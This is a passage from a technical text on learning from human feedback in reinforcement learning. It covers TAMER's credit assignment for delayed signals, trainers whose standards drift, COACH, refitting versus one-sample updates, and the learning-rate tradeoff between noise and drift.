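A programmer can also apply the credit to the reward instead of the features. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, describes both methods. When the credit goes to the reward, an 'n' gives the four steps in the table separate labels of 0, −0.25, −0.375 and −0.375. If several signals could refer to the same step, its label is the sum of its shares, as *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains. This method works with models that need a label for every single action, but the size of the labels then depends on how often the trainer presses.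 (Deep TAMER, a later version with a neural network, weights each action's own squared error by its credit.)

### What nineteen trainers achieved

Knox and Stone used Gaussian radial basis functions as features because the value of a push doesn't rise or fall steadily with position or velocity, so multiplying those two numbers directly by weights would be too crude. Each feature is a bell-shaped bump centred on one combination of position and velocity, large when the car's state is close to the centre and fading towards zero with distance. A signal therefore mainly changes the predictions for similar states. This also makes late reward less of a problem. The car moves only a little in 150 milliseconds, so as long as the agent repeats the same action, neighbouring steps have similar features and it matters little which of them gets the credit.

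Nineteen people trained agents, fifteen with a background in computer science and four without. Each person trained three agents for twenty episodes, where an episode is one attempt to reach the goal from a random position near the bottom of the valley. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice and combined the results of the other two. They measured performance by the time to the goal, with a score of −1 for every step.

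They compared the trained agents with Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from this count instead of from a person. It estimates the total future reward of each action, and the parameter λ controls how far back an unexpected result affects those estimates. Sarsa(λ) used the same kind of linear model and the same features as the trained agents, and Knox and Stone knew that it performed well on Mountain Car. They tuned one version to maximize total reward over the first 3 episodes and another to maximize it over 20.

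On average, the agents that people trained did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They also did better than the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, and about as well after that. Their early lead kept them ahead of both versions in cumulative reward for the whole run.

The comparison is fairer than the one in Tetris, because Knox and Stone ran both kinds of agent on the same task with the same features. It favours Sarsa(λ) in one respect, because the learning time leaves out the test episodes used for tuning. Knox and Stone tuned each version for fifty or more rounds, changing one parameter at a time, testing the agent and keeping the best value. The comparison also favours the human-trained agents, because the trainers' practice runs don't count and the trainers understood from the start what the car had to do.

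Results varied a lot between trainers. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. But Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results over all three runs, including the two they then compared. Luck would have produced some gap even among equally skilled trainers, so the plotted gap probably overstates the difference in skill. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, though four people are too few to draw a conclusion.

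The experiment shows that the whole system works with late signals, but not how much the credit calculation contributed. Knox and Stone didn't train agents that gave all the credit to the newest action, or that assumed a different delay.

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, returned to the task at seven steps per second, using the same credit assignment method over a much longer period. They noted that many autonomous agents eventually outperform agents trained only by people, so they combined the two approaches. Two of the researchers trained agents for ten of 500 episodes, starting at the beginning, after 20 episodes or after 60. When the agent added its predicted human reward to Sarsa(λ)'s estimates only while choosing an action, it did better than Sarsa(λ) alone at every starting time. When it added the prediction to the reward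 that Sarsa(λ) learned from, performance collapsed within 50 episodes after human training ended. Knox and colleagues trace the collapse to Sarsa(λ) summing the predictions over future steps. This fits TAMER's premise that human reward already takes the future into account.

### When the assumed delay is wrong

An incorrect delay does little harm while the agent repeats an action, because the candidate steps all look alike. It matters when the agent changes its action, which it must do on every swing in Mountain Car.

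Suppose the trainer in the earlier example takes 0.8 seconds to respond, and the agent corrected its push 0.6 seconds before the signal. With the range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, only correct pushes receive credit. So z = (1, 0), and the 'n' lowers the weight for the correct push by 0.1 and leaves the weight for the mistaken push unchanged. More feedback won't average this error out, because a consistently slow trainer will repeat it at every reversal.

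A wider range is safer but less informative. With a uniform delay from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds, half of the credit in this case goes to the mistake and half to the correction. Both weights fall by 0.05, so the agent learns nothing about which push is better. A range that is too wide mostly slows learning, but one that misses the action being judged can make the agent learn the opposite of what the feedback meant.

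Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested delayed feedback with simulated trainers, whose true delay they could set. In one task, an agent had to find the goal in an 8-by-8 maze, and the simulated trainer gave +1 for a move that brought it closer and −1 for any other. The feedback referred to the current move with probability 0.3, the previous move with probability 0.6 and the one before that with probability 0.1. The learning program assumed that all three were equally likely. Agents that combined a model of the feedback with ordinary reinforcement learning still learned faster than agents without feedback.

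This is encouraging, but the test was mild because the assumed distribution covered exactly the delays that could occur. A trainer slower than the program allows for would be a harder case.

The same experiments included an agent that ignored the delay and added the feedback directly to the reward from the maze. It beat an agent that received no feedback when its own feedback was immediate, but did only about as well when the feedback was delayed. In the maze results as Arakawa and colleagues describe them, delayed feedback was therefore useless to this agent but not harmful, although they write that ignoring the delay can have totally negative effects. This agent also lacked a separate model of human reward, unlike the agents that learned well, so ignoring the delay may not fully explain why it did worse than they did.

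### How later studies set the delay

The first delay distributions came from psychology. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), research on visual search, in which people look for an item in a display, inspired TAMER's delay model. Knox and Stone reproduce results from a 1984 visual search study by the psychologist William Hockley, who found that larger displays shifted the whole distribution of response times later, including the fastest responses. If judging an agent works similarly, harder judgements take longer, and no fixed delay distribution will suit every moment of a task.

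In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal modelled the trainer's delay as uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Their wheeled robot, Nexi, learned to move in response to an object the trainer carried. Nexi added a further delay because it needed time to accelerate after choosing a new action, so the trainer briefly kept seeing the old movement. If the new movement becomes visible 0.5 seconds after the robot chooses it, a trainer who responds to the end of the old movement 0.4 seconds later will give feedback 0.9 seconds into the new action, and all the credit will go to the new action instead of the old one.

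Knox and colleagues dealt with this by making actions longer, 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for moving forward or staying still. If feedback is delayed by at most 0.8 seconds, any signal in the last 1.7 seconds of a turn refers to that turn alone. They also had the robot repeat its previous action when several actions had the same predicted reward, which reduced the number of ambiguous changes. Knox, the only trainer, taught the robot five behaviours this way. The system sometimes lost track of the object without the trainer being able to tell, and this caused more failed sessions than the timing of actions did.

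In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) studied spoken feedback with 28 people working in pairs. One person in each pair, the teacher, watched a robot on a grid and guided it by saying only "yes" or "no". The robot had to carry a nut to a squirrel and avoid three bombs, and it moved every 1.25 seconds. The teacher believed the robot was listening, but the other person was steering it. That person could hear the teacher but couldn't see the nut, the squirrel or the bombs.

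The researchers then trained a TAMER model on the recordings, with a learning rate of 0.01. They divided the credit for each word among the last three steps, using a gamma distribution with the parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which Knox and Stone had given as an example. The distribution peaks at a delay of 0.28 seconds and has a long tail, with an average delay of 0.56 seconds. If a word arrives at the end of a step, the newest step gets about 94% of the credit, the one before it 6% and the third almost nothing. If it arrives 0.5 seconds into a step, the newest gets 53% and the previous one 45%. So even with steps this long, it can be unclear from the timing which step a word refers to.

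Some details of this set-up are questionable. Knierim and colleagues don't mention shifting the curve, and an unshifted curve puts 16% of the probability on delays below 0.2 seconds, which Knox and Stone rule out. They also multiply the reward by the credit. Suppose the model correctly predicts −0.8 for a bad move, and the teacher says "no" to the next move just as its step ends. The bad move gets 6% of the −1 reward, so its label is −0.06. If the model is fitted directly to that label, the update raises the prediction from −0.8 towards −0.06, although the teacher has only expressed disapproval. The credit-weighted features avoid this, because a step with little credit has little influence on the update.

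The study mainly tested whether tone of voice adds information. The teachers said "no" more loudly and with more energy than "yes" in 13 of the 14 sessions, and they said "yes" more often overall. Knierim and colleagues scaled the rewards by loudness, energy and pitch and tested the resulting model on the four sessions with complete records. For three of the four teachers, it chose the best move in significantly more situations than a model trained on the words alone. The sample is small, and because both models used the same delay, the result doesn't show whether the gamma distribution was a good choice.

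*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), which studies a related problem, suggests that the delay can change during training. In the study, people supervised a simulated vehicle and took over when it made mistakes. Late interventions generally taught the agent less than prompt ones. A driver who brakes just before a tree shows the agent how to avoid the tree, but not how to avoid leaving the road. Zhu and colleagues described the delay by how much error the supervisor tolerated before stepping in, rather than in seconds, and asked the human supervisors to estimate this afterwards.

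Their method then learns which steps were at fault by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that led to an intervention should have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided the supervisor was no more tolerant during the uneventful stretch. An action that often appears in uneventful stretches will therefore tend to get a low cost, even if it sometimes comes just before an intervention. A TAMER agent can't correct misplaced blame this way, because it learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback. Zhu and colleagues can use the uneventful stretches because they assume the supervisor would have stepped in once the errors exceeded a known tolerance.

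They also expect supervisors to wait longer as the agent improves, because people come to trust it to recover from small errors by itself. If a trainer also waited longer to give reward signals, the delays would gradually move outside a fixed range, and the algorithm would begin to credit the wrong actions as the agent's performance improved.

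## A trainer whose standards change: one-sample updates or refitting

A trainer's delay may change during a session, and so may the reward the trainer gives to a particular action. This was one of the original reasons for using one-sample updates. Knox and Stone (2008) call human reward functions moving targets and conclude that the model should learn incrementally and give recent labels more weight. The method also has practical justifications. Labels arrive one at a time, trainers want to see a press take effect at once, memory use stays constant, and the computation per label grows linearly with the number of features, d.

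### What one-sample updates save

The fact that labels arrive singly doesn't rule out refitting, because a program can refit after every press. What matters is whether it can finish before the agent's next action. Recursive least squares does this without going back over old labels. Besides the weights, it keeps a table P with d rows and d columns, which records how firmly the labels so far determine each combination of weights. For each new label it computes

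k = Px / (1 + x·Px)

w ← w + k(h − w·x)

P ← P − k(Px)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The second line is the one-sample update with k in place of αx. The vector k is large in directions that earlier labels left open and small in directions they have already settled. If the model has a single feature that always equals 1 and P starts out very large, k is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and the prediction is the running average of the labels.

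The price is about d² multiplications per label, compared with d for the one-sample update. Solving the equations from scratch takes about d³.

| Number of features | One-sample update (d) | Recursive least squares (d²) | Solving from scratch (d³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (Knox and Stone's count for Tetris) | 22 | 484 | 10,648 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 69 billion |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10¹⁸ |

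A processor that does a billion multiplications a second can do 484 in half a microsecond. For 4,096 features, it needs about 17 milliseconds, well within the 150 milliseconds between actions in Mountain Car, and the table P takes up about 134 megabytes. Computing time and memory therefore matter very little when choosing between the methods for small linear models. They become decisive at a million weights, where P alone would fill eight terabytes. Models of that size are usually neural networks, for which the least-squares formulas don't apply anyway.

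Storing the labels also takes little memory. Five hundred Tetris labels with 22 features each come to 11,000 numbers. Even the chat agent Cobot, which took feedback from a whole online community, received only 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users in five months (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*).

The argument that trainers should see their feedback take effect has better support. Isbell and colleagues expected users to lose interest quickly unless they could see their training change Cobot's behaviour, and they kept its model of each user small so that it would learn fast. But this favours learning a lot from each label, whereas a small gradient step often leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

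### What a refit gets out of each label

In the small Tetris model with two features, the one-sample learner (α = 0.1) first received a label of −1 for a placement that made one hole and raised the pile by two rows. It then needed four 'n' presses on placement B, which only makes a hole, before it ranked both A and C, which only raise the pile, above B.

A least-squares fit does better. After the first label, many weights fit exactly, and the smallest are (−0.2, −0.4), so the agent also chooses B. The 'n' on B then leaves only one solution, (−1, 0), which penalizes only holes and ranks both A and C above B. Refitting needs one press on B to learn what took the one-sample learner four, because it combines the new label with the old one, which the one-sample learner has discarded. The first placement earned −1 with a hole and two extra rows, and a hole alone also earns −1, so the extra rows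 carry no penalty.

If the trainer presses 'p' on B by mistake, the refitted model predicts +1 for B, while the one-sample learner predicts only 0.01. Even so, the mistake takes about the same effort to correct in both. The refitted model ranks A and B equally after two corrective 'n' presses, and both models prefer A after the third.

Small steps are slower still. With a single feature equal to 1 and the learning rate of 0.01 that Knox and Stone suggest, a hundred labels of +1 move the prediction from 0 to only 0.63, whereas a refit reaches 1 with the first label. In 2009, Knox and Stone acknowledged that with small steps and so few samples, the model's output might never reach the true human reward function. They relied on the predictions being in the right order.

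The best argument for refitting is that human labels are much scarcer than computation. Of Cobot's 254 trainers, 218 gave it 20 or fewer rewards and punishments. If such a trainer's standards stay the same, discarding a label after one small update wastes most of what the agent could have learned from it.

Refitting needs a safeguard at the start. With 22 weights and ten labels, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly but can make very different predictions for new boards. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights, which in recursive least squares amounts to starting with a smaller P. The programmer has to choose the size of this penalty, much as one has to choose α for the one-sample learner.

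### When the target moves

All of this assumes that old labels are still true. Suppose a trainer who rates every action on a scale gives +1 to an action 100 times, then comes to expect more and gives it 0. The program has to count this 0 as a rating, because if it treated 0 as silence, as the Tetris agent does, no method could detect the change. The table compares learners that predict a single number for this action.

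| Learner | Prediction after 20 ratings of 0 | Ratings of 0 needed to bring the prediction below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all labels | 0.83 | 101 |
| One-sample update, α = 0.1 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Least squares with forgetting, λ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Least squares with forgetting, λ = 0.98 | 0.64 | 31 |
| Average of the last 50 labels | 0.60 | 26 |
| Average of the last 20 labels | 0 | 11 |

The plain average stays close to the old standard because it gives ratings from the start of the session as much weight as the latest one. The one-sample learner removes a tenth of its error at each step, so after 20 steps 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 of the error remains.

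Refitting can also track a trainer's changing standards. Least squares with a forgetting factor λ multiplies the influence of every old label by λ each time a new one arrives. Recursive least squares does this by replacing the 1 in the formula for k with λ and dividing the new P by λ. For a single constant feature, k then settles at 1 − λ, so λ = 0.9 gives the same result as α = 0.1. A sliding window refits on only the most recent labels. Both methods meet Knox and Stone's two requirements, since they favour recent labels and can update after each press.

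Their advantage over the one-sample update shrinks when the target moves quickly. With λ = 0.9, all the labels together count as much as ten fresh ones, too few to determine 22 weights. Engineers usually set λ between 0.98 and 1, and at 0.98 the labels together count as much as 50 fresh ones.

Forgetting also affects situations that haven't come up for a while. Suppose a trainer teaches an agent about holes and then spends 200 presses on column heights, all for placements that leave the number of holes unchanged. The weight for holes stays the same during those presses, with or without forgetting. The next label about holes changes the one-sample learner's weight by the usual small step. With forgetting, the earlier labels about holes have lost nearly all their influence, so the new label almost replaces them. This helps if the trainer's view of holes has changed, but hurts if the new press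 was a mistake.

### How much human reward moves

Knox and Stone were more cautious in 2009 than in 2008 about claiming that a trainer's standards change. In 2008 they stated as a finding from the Cobot study that people don't have a consistent reward function. In 2009 they called the claim that standards change a conjecture, supported by intuition and some evidence, and said they had not tested it.

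The Cobot study gives the conjecture only partial support. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game called a roll call or staying silent. The average reward it received fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that users grow bored, and a feature they enjoyed when it was new starts to irritate them. The researchers had often seen this in the chat world but found it difficult to quantify. The other is that satisfied users stop giving feedback, which they support with data from their most active trainer, User M. This user gave feedback 594 times and clearly preferred roll calls. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M with a probability of 0.99, and User M's feedback became less frequent.

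If a learner skips updates when the trainer is silent, a change in the labels hurts it but less frequent feedback does not. Isbell and colleagues could not measure such a change. Boredom also differs from rising standards, because a bored user can turn against an action without expecting anything better from the agent.

Some apparent drift may be a fixed preference that the features fail to describe. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated the same one. If the features left out recent roll calls, this user's preference would appear to change. Cobot's features did include them, so the model could represent the preference with constant weights. When such a feature is missing, adding it works better than forgetting old labels, because the user will enjoy a new roll call again after a break.

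The most direct test came from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They noted that trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, but that tiredness could explain this. So they tested whether people praise or criticize the same action depending on how the learner has behaved so far.

The researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog, which had to walk to a yellow cell as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between punishment (−50) and reward (50), with "Do Nothing" at zero. The researchers had told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and shown them how each kind of dog behaves. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted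 route.

The dog didn't learn. Its behaviour in the first two episodes depended on the participant's group, and in the third every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third episode, when all participants saw the same action in the same place.

| Group | First two episodes | Third episode | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
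| Improving | Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

The improving group's ratings differed from every other group's (p < 0.01). For an identical step, the improving and steady groups' ratings differed by 28 points on a 100-point scale.

The result for the improving group alone is weaker. Its mean is above zero with p < 0.05 only in a one-sided test. The reported Z of 1.71 would give a two-sided p of about 0.09. The experiment also compared different people, and the researchers had described the dog to them in advance. It shows that a trainer's view of the learner affects the reward. This makes it plausible that one person's ratings fall over a long session as the agent improves, but the experiment didn't measure that.

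### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the problem is more than a moving target. If a reward means "better than you usually do", a regression has no fixed reward function to find. A learner that tracks the labels faster only follows the most recent comparison more closely.

They propose the advantage function as a better model of feedback:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

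Here Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as it currently does. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over actions, weighted by how often the agent chooses each one in s.

In their preprint, MacGlashan and colleagues use three actions to explain how an action can receive praise at first and criticism later. Suppose the actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 1 and the middle action gets feedback of 2 − 1 = +1. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, V is about 3 and the middle action gets 2 − 3 = −1. Praise for the best action fades to zero as the agent adopts it.

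These labels can mislead a reward model. Suppose the agent moves from the worst of three actions to the middle one and then to the best. The trainer gives +1 to the middle action when the agent first takes it, and later gives +1 to the best action for the same reason. A model trained on these two labels ranks the two actions equally, although the trainer always clearly preferred the best one.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore use the feedback to change the agent's policy directly. A policy gives the probability π(s, a) of choosing action a in state s, and it depends on adjustable numbers θ. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), makes this update after feedback h:

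θ ← θ + α h ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in this direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged. The update doesn't subtract a prediction from the feedback, so mild praise can't act as criticism.

The agent takes action a with probability π(s, a), so dividing by π(s, a) cancels that probability, and the average step in state s is α times the sum of h∇π(s, a) over all actions. If h equals Q(s, a) on average, this is the standard formula for the direction in which a policy's expected future reward increases fastest. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) doesn't change the average step, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and any term that is the same for every action cancels out. Feedback in the form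 of an advantage therefore leads COACH to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

If the policy has one preference number per action and turns these numbers into probabilities with softmax, praise of +1 raises the chosen action's number by α(1 − π(s, a)). The increase is therefore smaller for actions the agent already takes often. With α = 0.05, it is 0.045 for an action the agent takes 10% of the time and 0.005 for one it takes 90% of the time.

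The guarantee holds only if feedback matches the advantage on average, and the trainer can't see the agent's probabilities. MacGlashan and colleagues say that in practice the trainer estimates them by watching. Their own dog experiment doesn't fit the formula very well. A dog that repeats its usual detour does neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is about zero, yet the steady group gave it −18.3 on average. Under the formula, the degrading group should have been the harshest, but its mean was −10.8, which doesn't differ significantly from the steady group's. Participants seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's record and partly against the route they were supposed to teach.

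COACH is a one-sample method. It takes a single gradient step after each feedback signal, then discards the signal. If the advantage account is right, there is good reason to discard it, because old feedback compares an action with a policy that the agent no longer follows. A refit that treated this feedback as current would train the agent on outdated comparisons.

### COACH and TAMER on the same tasks

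MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated 8-by-5 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a row of bad cells. A program gave the feedback. When it rewarded correct actions regardless of the agent's policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When it gave each action's advantage under the current policy, COACH did best. TAMER started very badly. Its median run caught up after about ten episodes, but 29% of its runs never improved in 100 episodes.

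This result is weak evidence against the squared-error update, because the simulated TAMER didn't use it. It changed its estimate by αf, where f is the feedback, without subtracting the prediction. Its estimates were therefore running totals, and the estimate for an action praised a hundred times still included all of that praise. The squared-error update replaces old labels with new ones and might have performed better or worse. The result still shows that a learner can fail if it treats comparisons as absolute scores.

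The robot experiment used TAMER with its usual credit assignment. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers trained it with a game controller that sent +1, +4 or −1. COACH handled late signals by assigning them to events about 0.2 seconds earlier and keeping a fading record of earlier steps, so a single reward could also strengthen the actions that led up to it.

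With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones, such as following a ball. It did not learn to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, because it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while the trainer was teaching it about the cylinder. It also did not learn to approach the cylinder by first following the ball there. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this second failure to TAMER's inability to reward a long series of actions, which is unrelated to drift.

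They also constructed a case in which rewarding the TAMER robot for a behaviour made it abandon that behaviour. The trainer first taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal. The trainer then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but it started moving after the trainer rewarded it once.

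As with the mild reprimand in Tetris, the sign of the prediction error determines whether the update raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 3 for staying and 2.8 for moving forward, α is 0.1 and the squared features add up to 2. A single reward of 1 for staying gives an error of −2 and changes that prediction by 0.1 × 2 × (−2) = −0.4. The new prediction is 2.6, so moving forward now ranks first, whereas the robot would have stayed if the trainer had given no feedback.

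MacGlashan and colleagues blame TAMER's treatment of feedback as examples of a reward function. But in this case a refit might have kept the robot in place. If the model had stored ten labels of 3 for staying in similar circumstances, adding one label of 1 would lower their average only to 2.82, just above 2.8. Stored labels about the ball would also have preserved the first lesson while the trainer taught the second. The one-sample update forgets because it favours recent labels, which also lets it adapt to a trainer whose standards really have changed.

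The robot comparison is also informal. One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately reduced praise for behaviours the robot had already mastered. Animal trainers learn to do this, and COACH is designed for feedback that changes this way. Knox's success in training the robot Nexi with TAMER has the same limitation. Neither result shows which method would work better with a trainer who has never seen either.

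Later work has mostly built on the advantage account. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH and also treats feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues analyse COACH under reward, policy and advantage feedback, because an agent should respond well to whichever scheme its trainer is likely to use.

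### Keeping a reward model anyway

Defenders of reward models have a good reply to the advantage account. At any moment, the advantage subtracts the same V(s) from every action in a state, so it ranks the actions exactly as Q does, and a TAMER agent needs only that ranking. Problems arise only when the model mixes labels from times when the agent behaved differently.

A model can allow for this by learning a separate baseline for each period. Suppose again that the three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and that the trainer's zeros count as labels. In the first period, the worst action earns 0 and the middle one +1, so the middle action is better by 1. In the second, the middle action earns 0 and the best one +1, so the best action is better than the middle one by 1. A least-squares fit with one baseline per period recovers the full order. The fit needs labels from both periods, so this kind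 of drift is a reason to keep old labels and interpret them relative to their own period's baseline.

*Pref-GUIDE* applies a similar idea to real people. It uses the GUIDE dataset, in which 50 people rated an agent continuously for five minutes in one game and ten minutes in each of two others. The method takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and compares the rated behaviours in all 45 possible pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it counts the pair as a tie. The reward model then learns which behaviour in each pair the person preferred, so a standard that rises over several minutes has almost no effect on the labels.

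The paper's direct evidence for drift comes mostly from plots showing that very similar behaviours received very different ratings, including pairs at least 100 time steps apart. Changing standards would produce this pattern, but so would careless rating. A more informative experiment found that agents performed noticeably worse when the method compared ratings from the whole session instead of those within five seconds of each other. This suggests that standards changed slowly, because if the inconsistency were purely random, ratings far apart in time should be about as comparable as neighbouring ones.

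With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons did better in all three games than GUIDE's agents, whose reward model was trained by regression on the ratings themselves. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's agents in one game, a treasure search. The paper attributes this to noise and bias in the weaker feedback. Short windows remove slow drift but don't correct for inconsistent ratings from one second to the next.

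A more ambitious approach is to model how the person changes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) points out that people may still be discovering what they like, as when someone hears a kind of music for the first time. The paper models people as learners, but they demonstrate behaviour rather than rate it. In several of its test problems, a demonstrator who was still learning revealed more about the underlying preferences than one whose behaviour was fixed. The benefit depends on a reasonably accurate model of how the person learns, and whether it carries over to ratings is an open question.

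Researchers could use the GUIDE ratings to compare one-sample updates and refitting more directly. They could replay each person's ratings in order and have three learners predict every rating from the earlier ones: a one-sample learner, a plain refit and a refit with forgetting. If forgetting improved the predictions, that would be evidence of drift and show how quickly old ratings become less useful. If the plain refit predicted best, the inconsistency would be mostly noise, and keeping every label would make sense.

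## One stream, several learning rates: speed, noise and stability

In any comparison between one-sample updates and refitting, the result for the one-sample learner depends on its learning rate α. A high rate brings the prediction quickly to the trainer's opinion, but it also lets every careless press move the prediction. A stream of labels for a single action shows this most clearly. The model needs only one feature, which always equals 1, so its single weight w is also its prediction and the update rule becomes

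w ← w + α(h − w)

Suppose the trainer's opinion of the action stays at 1, but the presses vary, and the first four labels are 2, 0, 2 and 0. A learner that starts at 0 with α = 0.5 predicts 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.63 after these labels. With α = 0.1 it predicts 0.2, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.33, and with α = 0.01 it has reached only 0.04 after all four. The fastest learner reaches 1 after one label but then moves away with each variation in the labels, while the slowest hardly reacts to the variation but is still far from 1.

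### Speed and noise

Let v be the trainer's true value for the action. If every label equalled v, each update would multiply the difference between w and v by 1 − α, so after t labels a fraction (1 − α)^t of the initial error would remain. Removing 90% of that error would take 22 labels at α = 0.1 and 230 at α = 0.01.

Real labels scatter around v. Let each one be v plus a random part with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of the others, and let M be the expected squared difference between w and v. After an update, the new difference is 1 − α times the old one plus α times the random part of the label. Those two quantities are independent, so their expected squares add up:

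new M = (1 − α)²M + α²σ²

The error stops shrinking when the new M equals the old one, which happens at

M = α²σ² / (1 − (1 − α)²) = ασ² / (2 − α)

With a constant learning rate α, the expected squared error settles at a noise floor of ασ²/(2 − α), where σ² is the variance of a single label. The average of n labels has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so the floor equals the error from averaging (2 − α)/α labels. For α = 0.1, a learner is no more precise after a thousand labels than if it had averaged 19 of them.

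### When the trainer's value moves

Now let v take a random step with mean 0 and variance q between one label and the next. Each step adds q to the expected squared error, and the same calculation gives

M = (α²σ² + q) / (2α − α²)

The table uses σ = 1 and q = 0.01, so the trainer's value typically moves by about 1 over 100 labels.

| α | Labels needed to remove 90% of the initial error | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total long-run error |
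|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

At α = 0.01, nearly all the error comes from drift, because the prediction trails behind the trainer. At α = 0.5, nearly all of it comes from noise. Setting the slope of M to zero gives α²σ² = q(1 − α) at the best rate. When drift is slow, 1 − α is close to 1 and the best rate is about √q/σ, which is 0.1 here. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, use the same one-feature stream and give the exact answer for σ = 1, which they credit to a 1981 report by Richard Sutton:

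α = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

For q = 0.01, the best rate is 0.095. The exact value matters little, because halving or doubling it raises the error by only about a quarter.

Assuming a random walk is optimistic, because its steps partly cancel. Suppose instead that trainers become steadily more demanding, so the reward for a given action falls by Δ with every label. The prediction then settles Δ/α above the true value, because at that distance each update moves w by Δ. If the reward falls by 1 over 100 labels, Δ is 0.01, and a learner with α = 0.01 ends up trailing by 1. The best learning rate is about 0.07 for this steady decline and about 0.01 for a random walk with steps of the same typical size.

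Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, bound the tracking error of gradient descent by an initial-error term that shrinks exponentially, a noise term proportional to α and a drift term proportional to Δ²/α². *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) derives a bound with the same structure for the total error over a run. If the problem's constants equal 1, the bound's noise term is exactly ασ²/(2 − α) per label.

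These bounds must hold for steady drift, so they give higher learning rates than a random walk needs. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the formula of Sahu and colleagues gives a rate of about 0.43. The stream in the table has steps of the same typical size but in random directions, and there that rate would produce an error of about 0.29, almost three times the minimum. A programmer therefore needs to know how fast the trainer's standards change and whether they change randomly or in one direction.

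### The stability limit with several features

With several features, one update multiplies the error on the sample it uses by 1 − α‖x‖². For x = (1, 2), ‖x‖² is 5, so α = 0.1 halves the error and α = 0.2 removes it. With α = 0.4 the factor is −1, and the prediction ends up equally far from the label on the other side. With α = 0.5 the factor is −1.5, so if the trainer kept giving the same label for this placement, each update would overshoot by more than the last.

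A short calculation shows that the same limit protects the weights. Suppose some weights w* predict the trainer's true values exactly, and let e = w − w* be the learner's distance from them. For a label without noise, the prediction error is −e·x, so the update replaces e with e − α(e·x)x. Its squared length is then

‖e‖² − α(2 − α‖x‖²)(e·x)²

The second term reduces the distance if 2 − α‖x‖² is positive, that is, if

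α < 2/‖x‖²

If α satisfies this condition for the longest feature vector that can occur, no noise-free update can push the weights further from w*. A higher rate may still work when long vectors are rare, but some updates may then push the weights further away.

Label noise with variance σ² adds α²σ²‖x‖² on average. If every feature vector has the same squared length B, the gain and the loss balance when the expected squared error of the predictions is

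αBσ² / (2 − αB)

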